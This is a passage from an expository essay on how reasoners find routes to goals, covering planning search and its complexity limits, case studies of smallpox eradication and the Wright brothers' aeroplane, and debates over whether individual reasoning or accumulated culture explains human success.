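4. Take the action once it is possible, then compare again.

A blind solver could try one number after another for x in the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. A solver using means-ends analysis instead compares the equation with the form a solution must have, which is x alone on the left and a number on the right. The 2x on the right is a difference, and subtracting it from both sides leaves 3x + 3 = 15. Subtracting 3 gives 3x = 12, and dividing by 3 gives x = 4. Newell and Simon used the general form of this equation as an example of a search that never branches, because the difference at each stage indicates the next step.

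The algebra requires no detour, but the third step of the method can lead a farmer who wants wheat to dig for iron ore. The ground needs ploughing, which requires a plough, and a good plough requires iron, which comes from ore. But the farmer must already know that ploughs break ground and that ore contains iron. Similarly, users of GPS had to specify which actions reduced which differences.

### When subgoals stop helping

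Means-ends analysis can go wrong even with three toy blocks. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. A planner that begins with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. A planner that begins with "B on C" can put B there immediately, but this buries A under both other blocks. The plan that works is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

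Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, observed that GPS could solve such problems if "C on the table" were the first subgoal, since it would then build the stack from the bottom up. Rubik's Cube is harder because GPS needed subgoals in an order that would never require undoing an earlier one, and every published solution Korf knew of sometimes moves pieces that are already in place.

Korf tested whether a simple measure of progress could guide the search, using a small version of the cube, two pieces wide. It has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to find the true distance of each from the solution. He tried four plausible measures, such as the number of pieces in the right position. None correlated positively with nearness to the solution, and the states that looked closest to solved were further away than average. A solver that always moved toward the states that looked closest would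 get stuck, as Köhler's dog did at the fence.

Korf's program found sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces, put them back and leave one more piece in place. With these sequences, it could reach one subgoal after another. The full-sized cube has about 4 × 10^19 states, and Korf estimated that a brute-force search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it. His program's solutions were about as short as an average person's, or shorter.

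Bacchus and Yang point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that a reasoner must solve interacting subproblems together. In the twelve-step example, if two of the three-step stretches interact, the reasoner must search them as a single six-step stretch, which has a million possible sequences. If all four interact, there are again a trillion sequences to search.

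The reasoner also has to know which subgoals to aim at. Testing one set of subgoals means trying 4,000 sequences, so the reasoner could test 250 million sets before trying as many sequences as blind search, but only 500 before trying as many as a search from both ends. It can therefore make many poor guesses, but random ones would be useless. If every sequence leads to a different state and only one route works, a billion states lie nine steps from the start and only one of them is on the route. Testing a set of subgoals for each of those states would mean trying four times as many sequences as blind search.

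A reasoner can find good subgoals by solving a simplified problem first and using its solution as an outline. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. It can usually ignore the doors while it plans, because it can open them on the way, but not if its task is to open a particular door. Programmers normally decided by hand what a planner should ignore, which Knoblock called "largely a black art". His program ALPINE made the choice for each problem in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds, and its outlines significantly reduced the search on several kinds of problem, including machine-shop scheduling.

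Outlines can make the work grow in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially, as in the example with seven subgoals. But *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* says that the assumptions behind this result would be hard to guarantee in general. One assumption is that the planner can fill in the outline. In experiments with two planning programs, Bacchus and Yang found that outlines saved work only when the planner could complete most of them. Otherwise, planning with outlines was sometimes slower than planning without them.

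### Steps that fail

So far every action has done what the reasoner expected. Suppose instead that each of the twelve steps works 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or 28 per cent, even though the plan is correct. If the reasoner can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step fails only 1 per cent of the time and the whole route works 89 per cent of the time.

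| Length of route | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 28% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

If each step of a twelve-step route fails 10 per cent of the time, better planning that halved the failure rate to 5 per cent would raise the chance of completing all twelve steps only to 54 per cent. So a reasoner that tests and corrects its work can do better than one that plans more carefully but never checks.

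Retries help only if the reasoner notices that a step has failed. If it noticed half the failures, one retry per step would bring the chance of success to 51 per cent. Retries also do little when a mistaken belief caused the failure, since a second attempt based on the same belief will usually fail in the same way. Some steps allow only one attempt or take too long to repeat.

The timing of tests also matters. A reasoner that can check each step, and repeats it until it works, needs about 13 step attempts on average to complete the twelve-step route. If it can check only at the end and must start again after every failure, it needs about 42. Subgoals are therefore also useful as places to check the work before going on.

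### Knowledge and computation

GPS could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, but it never became useful for practical problems. Newell spent much of the next three decades working on the limitations and inflexibilities of GPS and the other early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). The method was general, but people had to describe each new problem to the program as a set of states and actions. In 1976 Newell and Simon still regarded the question of how a system could produce such a description itself as a research frontier.

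Newell and Simon's evidence from chess suggested that knowledge could replace much of the search. Programs of the time examined as many as a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. A master recognises about 50,000 patterns of pieces, and each suggests moves worth considering. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, because a player who knows enough goes almost directly to a good move.

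DENDRAL was one of the few programs credited with expert performance. Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg had supplied it with a chemist's knowledge for identifying molecules. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat later generalized from this experience, arguing in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that programs perform well mainly because of the knowledge they contain about their subject. By 1985, according to Korf, it was "almost an axiom" of AI research that powerful problem solving in realistic settings needs a large amount of knowledge.

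Newell and Simon had thought brute-force search an unpromising way to play chess well, but Deep Blue relied on enormous amounts of it to beat Kasparov. The machine learning researcher Richard Sutton cited that match as evidence in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their programs, but that general methods that could use more computation later overtook those programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from growing computing power.

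These positions conflict less than they seem to. A system that has learned from millions of examples contains a great deal of knowledge that nobody entered by hand. Korf's cube program was a small early example, because it used a general method to find move sequences that are useful only for solving the cube. Sutton's argument is a strong one against writing all the knowledge into a system, but it doesn't show that a system can solve hard problems without knowledge. A general reasoner could therefore be broad because it can learn about many subjects, but it would then also need something to learn from.

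More computing power alone does little for blind search. With ten options at each step, ten times as much computing power extends the search by one step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, but blind search would reach only ten steps further. With enough computing power to check a trillion sequences, blind search can look 12 steps ahead. A reasoner that could rule out seven of the ten options at each step could look 25 steps ahead with the same computing power.

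The tenfold estimate combines better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gains at about 1.5 times for computing power per dollar, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency, meaning that reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much computation each year. Algorithms improved about twice as fast as hardware, mostly through many small changes, with only a small part of the gain coming from breakthroughs. But hardware and spending together account for a factor of 3.75, so recent progress has depended heavily on using more computation as well as on using it more efficiently.

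### The worst case and ordinary problems

A result in complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any search method could make every planning problem manageable. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a standard form of planning named after an early robot planner. Each problem consists of conditions that can be true or false (such as "A is on B"), a starting state, a goal, and actions with preconditions and effects. With 300 conditions there are about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

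Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Bylander proved this by writing each step of a memory-limited computer as a planning action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, are still working out what happens under tighter restrictions.

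Computer scientists generally assume, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution. If they are right, no reasoner can quickly solve every planning problem, however intelligent. Bylander stressed that the result doesn't depend on how the planner works.

But this is about the hardest cases, and ordinary problems may be much easier. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that most of the benchmark problems researchers use to test planners belong to easier classes, and many planners handle them well. One reason for the gap is that the shortest plan can be exponentially long. With 100 conditions, it could have around 10^30 steps, which would take about 40,000 billion billion years at one step a second. Even a reasoner that already had the plan could not reach such an end in practice. If we ask only for plans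 of reasonable length, the problem becomes NP-complete. It is still hard in the worst case, but a reasoner can check a proposed plan quickly.

Finding a plan that works can also be much easier than finding the best one. To rearrange stacks of toy blocks, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Yudkowsky's argument requires only some route, though a reasoner with little time or material may need a short one.

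Simple methods exploit the structure of many ordinary problems. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, describes a search that, in its simplest version, keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. With 100 possible facts, this version explores from at most 100 of the 10^30 possible states. A version that looks for new pairs of facts explores from at most 10,000.

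*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) shows that the simplest version can uncover any chosen block in a pile, and that the version with pairs can put one chosen block on another. Neither can arrange all the blocks in every case, but a planner can often split such a task into subgoals that these searches can achieve. However, people wrote the benchmark problems and may have favoured problems that are easy for people to describe and solve.

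Even the hardest problems in Bylander's analysis are simpler than most real ones in one respect, because the planner knows the starting state and exactly what every action does. Someone looking for a cure for ageing lacks this knowledge and would have to discover many of the possible actions before searching for a sequence that works.

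## What smallpox vaccination and the aeroplane show

The people who eradicated smallpox and the people who learned to fly had to discover many of the actions they took along the way, rather than just put a known list of actions in order. Yudkowsky credits both achievements to the same trick, and enough is known about each to examine step by step what reasoning contributed.

### From variolation to vaccination

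Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it, and survivors rarely caught it again. By the sixteenth century, practitioners in China were deliberately infecting healthy people by blowing powdered scabs from mild cases up their noses. Elsewhere in Asia and in Africa, people rubbed material from a smallpox sore into a scratch. Both methods, known as variolation, usually caused a milder infection and killed only 1 to 2 per cent of those treated. Variolation therefore lowered a person's risk of death if their chance of catching smallpox without it was more than about 3 to 7 per cent, and in an eighteenth-century European city the chance was much higher.

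Variolation, which means deliberately giving someone smallpox to protect them from it, is a very indirect route. Nobody knows who first thought of it, so we can't tell how much was reasoning and how much was lucky observation. Later improvements came largely from practice. English doctors, who adopted variolation in the 1720s, added deep cuts and heavy bleeding. The Suttons, a family of practitioners from Suffolk, used a shallow scratch, left out the bleeding and took material only from mild cases. They had treated more than 300,000 people by 1770.

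In English dairy country, many people believed that cowpox, a mild disease caught from cattle, protected them from smallpox. In 1774 a farmer called Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and sons with cowpox for this reason. In May 1796 Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, put matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of eight-year-old James Phipps. In July he variolated the boy, deliberately exposing him to smallpox, and the boy did not develop the disease. One case is weak evidence, and Jenner later collected more. The idea was already in circulation, so his main contribution was testing it. He could do so because variolation was an accepted practice.

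Jenner was also lucky that cowpox existed. A deadly human virus need not have a milder relative that protects against it, and this one also infected an animal that people milked by hand. Jenner used cowpox without knowing it was a virus, since nobody had evidence of viruses until the 1890s. In 1939 Allan Downie showed that the virus then used in smallpox vaccine was not cowpox but vaccinia, whose closest known relative is horsepox. People had used it for decades without noticing the difference. So a reasoner can sometimes reach an end without understanding why the route works, but Jenner's method would not have worked against a disease with no milder relative to use.

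### From a vaccine to the last case

At first, doctors kept the vaccine going by passing it from one person's arm to the next. In 1803 a Spanish expedition took it to the Americas by bringing along 22 orphan boys and infecting them two at a time. From the 1840s, producers also kept it going in cattle. Freeze-drying, which manufacturers adopted in the 1950s, let it survive for long periods without refrigeration. The bifurcated needle, introduced in the 1960s, holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs. It used about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods, and people with little training could use it. These steps required ingenuity about narrow practical problems, as well as pumps, refrigeration and steel that other industries had developed for other purposes.

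The World Health Organization took up smallpox eradication in 1958 and intensified its campaign in 1967. The original plan was to vaccinate most people in every affected country. At the end of 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that, so he located the current cases and vaccinated the people around them, a method now known as ring vaccination. It works because smallpox has no animal host, its rash makes cases easy to find, and vaccination within about three days of exposure can still prevent the disease. Of the later steps, this one owed the most to reasoning, because it got far more out of an existing vaccine.

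The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Health workers searched for further natural cases for more than two years before the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

Doctors eliminated smallpox by preventing it, although Yudkowsky writes that one trick "cured smallpox". They still had no effective drug for patients in the 1970s, and American regulators did not approve one until 2018. Someone in 1796 judging by the available treatments would have been right that a cure was far off but wrong to conclude that smallpox would always exist. Eliminating the disease was a different end from curing patients, and it turned out to be easier to reach.

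### Kelvin's and Newcomb's doubts about flight

The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1902 he told a newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. A *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, which is close to the estimate of Yudkowsky's imaginary observer. These statements mostly express disbelief, but the American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave reasons that readers can check.

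In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man would require some new metal or new force. He published a second article on the subject on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He later combined the two in a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, where he wrote that the case against long-distance flight with known materials and forces was as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact could be.

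His most fundamental objection, which also appears in *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the 1903 article, is that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. After three such doublings, a small machine that could hold up eight times its own weight could hold up only itself.

The geometry is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the larger machine flies no faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size and eight times the weight can stay up by flying about 41 per cent faster. It then needs a much more powerful engine, with roughly 11 times the power, but this doesn't rule out a large machine. Newcomb explained earlier in the same chapter that speed increases lift. He also conceded to Alexander Graham Bell that the law applies only to machines built on the same model.

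| Newcomb's doubt | What was sound | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Large machines cannot hold themselves up | Weight grows faster than wing area | The design and the speed stay the same |
| No metal is light and stiff enough for the wings | A thin metal sheet of the size he described would be too heavy or too floppy | The stiffness has to come from the sheet |
| Any engine failure would be fatal | Wings hold up a machine only while it moves through the air | Only the engine can keep it moving |
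| Landing would wreck the machine | It must still be moving through the air when it touches down | It would hit the ground at its full flying speed |

Newcomb wanted a metal that could form a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, weighing no more than a ton and as stiff as a board. A steel sheet of that size would weigh about three tonnes and bend under its own weight. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over light frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, as in a truss bridge. They took this arrangement from Octave Chanute, a civil engineer who had built gliders. Their whole aeroplane, with its pilot, weighed about 350 kilograms.

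Engine failure was dangerous but need not be fatal, because an aeroplane can glide. *The Early History of the Airplane* describes stopping the motor high in the air and coasting down as the Wrights' ordinary way of landing. Flying into a strong wind also helped, because it reduced the machine's speed over the ground. On their first powered flight, the machine moved at about 14 metres a second through the air but only about 3 metres a second over the ground.

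Doubts about engines had been well founded until shortly before. Chanute, introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright in 1901, recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor weighed 60 pounds (27 kilograms) per horsepower. At that rate, a twelve-horsepower engine, about as powerful as the one the Wrights used in 1903, would have weighed nearly as much as their aeroplane and its pilot. By 1901 steam engines weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower, and petrol engines were nearly as light. In the terms used earlier, powered flight had gone from unreachable with the resources of 1886 to merely undiscovered by 1901.

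Five years after the first flights, Newcomb still did not accept that there had been much practical progress, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908).

### How the Wrights found a route

In the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings that lift, an engine that drives them, and control of the machine in the air. He believed others had largely solved the first two. The inventor Hiram Maxim had built an 8,000-pound machine that could lift itself, but nobody could balance or steer it. Otto Lilienthal, a German who controlled his gliders by shifting his body, had made about 2,000 flights before a crash killed him in 1896. Wright estimated that these flights added up to only five hours of practice in five years.

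So the brothers worked on control first, using gliders, which cost little and needed no engine. They twisted the wings so that the two sides met the wind at different angles, which let the pilot restore balance without shifting his weight. This choice of subgoal probably saved them a great deal of money. Maxim spent $100,000 before he gave up, while the Wrights paid for their early experiments with what they could afford to spend on recreation.

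The Wright brothers were wrong to assume that others had solved the problem of the wings. In 1900 their first glider needed much stronger winds than they had calculated. They listed three possible causes: wings that curved too little, cloth that leaked air, and errors in Lilienthal's published table of lift. For 1901 they increased the curve and nearly doubled the wing area. The new glider produced a third of the predicted lift, according to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*.

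To predict lift, the Wright brothers had multiplied figures from Lilienthal's table by a standard number for the pressure of moving air, which dated back to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who studied windmills. They worked out that this number should be about 0.0033, not 0.005. The correction lowered the predicted lift by a third, but the glider had fallen short by two thirds, so they also suspected Lilienthal's table. Their own measurements later showed that the table was largely correct, according to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, a history of the tests. Much of the remaining gap probably came from applying the table to wings shaped differently from those Lilienthal had measured.

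They made those measurements in a small wind tunnel, with balances built from hacksaw blades and wire. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they tried more than 200 wing shapes over the winter of 1901 to 1902 and studied about 45 closely. They still had to run the experiments, but the tunnel made each one quick and cheap. At their earlier rate of one glider a year, testing 200 shapes would have taken two centuries.

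The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square plate tilted at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so odd that they nearly disbelieved it. They checked it with a weather vane that had two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each would be at 40 degrees when the vane pointed into the wind. If the measurement was right, the slightest disturbance would increase the pressure on one plate and turn the vane until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees, and this is what happened.

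The propellers are the best example of reasoning taking the place of experiment. The brothers had expected to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of ships' propellers there were only rules of thumb. They could not run a long series of trials, so they argued about the theory for months, sometimes until each had adopted the other's original view. They designed their first propellers entirely by calculation, though the calculations relied on the wind-tunnel measurements. These propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, which Wright and Wright put at about a third more than Maxim or Samuel Langley, another aeroplane builder, had achieved.

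After that, the brothers faced many problems they hadn't planned for. At their camp in North Carolina they found a flaw in one of the propeller shafts and sent the shafts to Ohio for repair. When one later cracked, Orville went to Ohio for solid steel replacements. The sprockets also kept working loose until the brothers fixed them with tyre cement, which they knew from their bicycle business. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last covered 260 metres in 59 seconds. The machine could still tip over in a turn, and they didn't fully solve that until September 1905.

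### What successes can show

These histories show that there are sometimes routes that well-informed people cannot see. They give almost no evidence of how often this happens, because a list of chosen successes looks the same whether people reach half of the ends they seek or one in a thousand.

Newcomb made nearly the same point in 1901. He rejected the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" when applied to something people had long sought and never found. He was wrong about aeroplanes, but his criticism of this inference is still correct.

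A fairer test begins with a list of ends that somebody made before knowing the outcome. Newcomb's article happens to contain one.

| End that Newcomb discussed in 1901 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Squaring the circle, trisecting any angle and doubling a cube | Mathematicians had already proved that a compass and straightedge cannot do any of them |
| Making rain by setting off dynamite in the sky | It never worked, though since the 1940s cloud seeding has sometimes drawn extra rain from suitable clouds |
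| A flying machine that carries a person | The Wrights flew one in 1903 |
| Controlling gravity | Nobody has found a way |
| Finding out whether Mars is inhabited | Spacecraft found no visible inhabitants but have not ruled out microbes |

This record is far more mixed than Yudkowsky's, but it is too short to give a success rate, and Newcomb chose some entries to illustrate failure. He also pointed out that people asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would have predicted flying machines but not the telegraph or the telephone. A list made in advance therefore misses successes nobody thought to seek. That matters less for Yudkowsky's argument, because he promises particular ends that people already want.

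People have tried hard for decades to predict earthquakes, without success. In 1985 American seismologists predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield, California, probably before 1993, because similar ones had struck there roughly every 22 years. They covered the area with instruments to detect warning signs, but the earthquake didn't come until 2004, and the instruments had recorded no clear warning. As of 2025, no one could reliably predict the time, place and size of a large earthquake, and seismologists disagreed about whether a usable signal exists. They can estimate the chance of an earthquake over several decades, but such forecasts serve a different end.

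The search for an HIV vaccine is a closer comparison to smallpox. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers soon knew the virus's full genetic sequence, whereas Jenner hadn't known that viruses existed. Yet in 2025, after several large trials had failed, there was still no approved vaccine. That year American regulators approved lenacapavir, a drug injected every six months that prevents nearly all HIV infections. As with smallpox, people's first aim was harder to achieve than another that served much the same purpose.

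Greater knowledge has not made up for HIV being a harder target than smallpox. People who survived smallpox became immune, which showed that the human body could learn to defeat the virus. Hardly anyone clears HIV naturally, and the virus changes quickly. Flight also had a natural model, and Newcomb called the bird the "only ray of hope" for a machine that had to land. A working example in nature is a good reason to think a route is more likely to exist, even before anyone searches for it. Earthquake prediction has no such example, but neither did the telephone, so the lack of one is far from decisive.

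### Could a better reasoner have been faster?

The last natural case of smallpox came 181 years after Jenner's test. Better reasoning could probably have led to the test sooner. Cowpox and variolation were present in England from the 1720s, so someone could have tried the same experiment about 70 years before Jenner. Ring vaccination also needed no new science.

But eradicating smallpox took more than new ideas. Before Jenner's trial, the English physician John Haygarth had already published a plan to exterminate smallpox from Great Britain through inoculation and isolation. Ending the disease everywhere required a vaccine that survived in hot countries, health workers who could reach remote villages, and governments willing to report cases and cooperate during the Cold War. A cleverer planner might have organised the campaign better, but it would still have had to wait for news of outbreaks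 and search for a long time to confirm that no cases remained.

The idea for the aeroplane also came long before the means to build it. George Cayley, an English landowner, sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, but he had no engine light enough to power it. Engineers developed light engines over the following century, mostly for ships, factories and cars. To build a working aeroplane sooner, a reasoner in Cayley's position would also have had to speed up much of that work.

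By the time the Wrights began, most of the materials existed, and better reasoning could have saved them more time. They already doubted the published lift figures in 1900, so they could have built the wind tunnel a year earlier. Wright and Wright note that recognised authorities disagreed by 50 per cent about basic wind pressure. A reasoner could infer from this that the pressure needed to be measured again, but not which value was right. The equations for airflow had been published in the 1840s, but nobody could solve them by hand for a real wing. A much better reasoner might have needed to test fewer wing shapes and make fewer glides, but it would still have needed some of both.

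The contrast with Maxim suggests that choosing the right problem can matter more than having a large budget. Even that lesson comes from looking at people who succeeded. Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher also began with gliders, and both died in crashes before they could fly with an engine.

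## Individual reasoning or accumulated culture as the source of human success

The Wright brothers inherited most of what they used, including the bracing of their wings from Chanute, their first lift figures from Lilienthal, and the light petrol engine from a century of other people's work. Yudkowsky credits such achievements to "one trick", the capacity to find causal routes to ends, but researchers who study human evolution disagree about how much that capacity explains. Some hold that people came to live almost everywhere on Earth because they are good at working out causes and improvising. Others hold that people succeeded by copying one another and, over many generations, improving practices that few of them understood.

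### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987, a niche being an organism's role in an ecosystem. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as shells, speed or poisons. Those defences change only over many generations, but a person can devise a trap in an afternoon. Pinker argues that people do this with mental models of how objects, animals and other people behave. Language and cooperation multiply the benefit, because someone who teaches a technique can still use it.

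Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an active burrow by a particular cloud of insects, burn pieces of old termite nest at the entrance, and seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. Then they listen at the ground for the animal to learn where to dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He laid the same length of vine along the ground to mark the line, and they dug up the armadillo on the next attempt. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

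Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) think this account gives individuals too much credit. In *The cultural niche*, they write that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to acquire everything needed to survive in even one habitat. To get through a winter in the central Canadian Arctic, a person needs a snow house, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, a harpoon for catching seals at their breathing holes, and tailored clothes of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. To hunt caribou, they need a powerful bow, which Inuit made from driftwood, horn and antler, with a web of sinew lashed to the back. Henrich developed the case at length in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*.

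On this account, tools can improve without anyone understanding them. If a bow can still be improved, about half of all small random changes will help, whereas most large changes will do harm. Someone who copies the best archer's bow in every detail gets the useful features along with the irrelevant ones, without needing to know which are which. The next generation starts from that bow instead of from a stick, so the population in effect carries out one long search in which each person has to take only a few steps.

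Boyd and colleagues describe a case that fits both accounts. Inuit hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks, because the kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate, made it badly, and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plate kept the kayak steady, and hunters improved it over the next fifty years. The crucial change was an accident, but Reimer had looked for a cause of the problem and borrowed an idea from a different kind of vessel.

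### Stranded explorers and lost tools

Intelligent strangers can fail to survive where local people live, which suggests that reasoning alone is not enough. In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne to cross Australia. On the way back, in April 1861, they and a third man, John King, reached their depot at Cooper Creek only hours after the party waiting there had left. The Yandruwandha people, who lived well along the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo. They ate large amounts but kept getting weaker, and by early July Burke and Wills were dead. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

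Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it probably removed much of the danger. The explorers had no way to know that they had left out a step. Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, poses a similar problem. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites Henrich's observation that long soaking and toasting make it edible, but that cyanide doses too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A sensible person who skipped part of this processing and tasted the result would conclude that it was safe.

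Sir John Franklin's naval expedition had more time and far better equipment. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that ice trapped his ships near King William Island in northern Canada for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". From 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

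The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men. Amundsen had a crew of six, while more than a hundred of Franklin's men had to find food at once in a region where Inuit lived in small groups. Expert hunters might also have failed to feed so many. Boyd and colleagues also picked expeditions that went wrong, just as Yudkowsky picked inventions that worked.

Their evidence from lost tools avoids some of these problems, because it concerns people in their own homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used for fishing. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and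 showed them how, they adopted the tools at once, and their population began to grow again.

Two generations of capable adults knew what they wanted and knew it was possible, but they did not work out how to get it. This is good evidence that a small group can't easily reconstruct the knowledge a larger one accumulated. It doesn't show how much reasoning went into making the first kayak.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

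Experiments can compare young children with other apes before schooling has had much effect. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved communicating, learning from others and reading their intentions. If humans differed from other apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on the physical and social tasks.

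| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

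Herrmann and colleagues found that children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks and did about twice as well on social ones. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills later make the rest of human thinking possible.

About two thirds of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration. The researchers tested this in only three trials per participant, always with a human demonstrator, but they reply that earlier studies found no sign that a human partner put apes at a disadvantage. The children also did better than the apes on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as using the noise from a shaken cup to tell where the reward was. The researchers therefore suggest that humans may instead be distinctive in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts,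 which is close to Pinker's view.

*Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead. The comparison can't show whether human physical reasoning matures later or two more years of language and teaching improved it.

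### Building a faster wheel

In a study published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and two others tested more directly whether a tool can improve while its makers' understanding doesn't. French students worked in chains of five, each trying to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and speeds. Each weight had twelve positions, so there were 20,736 possible settings, and a whole chain could try only 25.

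On their last attempt, the first people in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth averaged 146, close to the maximum of about 154. But on ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster, the first people scored 4.6 and the fifth 4.5. In a second set of chains, where participants also passed on a written theory, the wheels improved at much the same rate. People who inherited a theory about one of the two factors, such as keeping the weights near the hub, understood that factor better and the other worse.

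*The elephant in the room*, by the Lyon researchers Osiurak and Reynaud, had argued that work on culture neglects technical reasoning, their term for the ability to reason about physical objects. Their team noticed that every question on the Lille test offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong and could have distorted the scores. They rebuilt the wheel, removed that option, used longer tests and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed, according to the team's own account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*.

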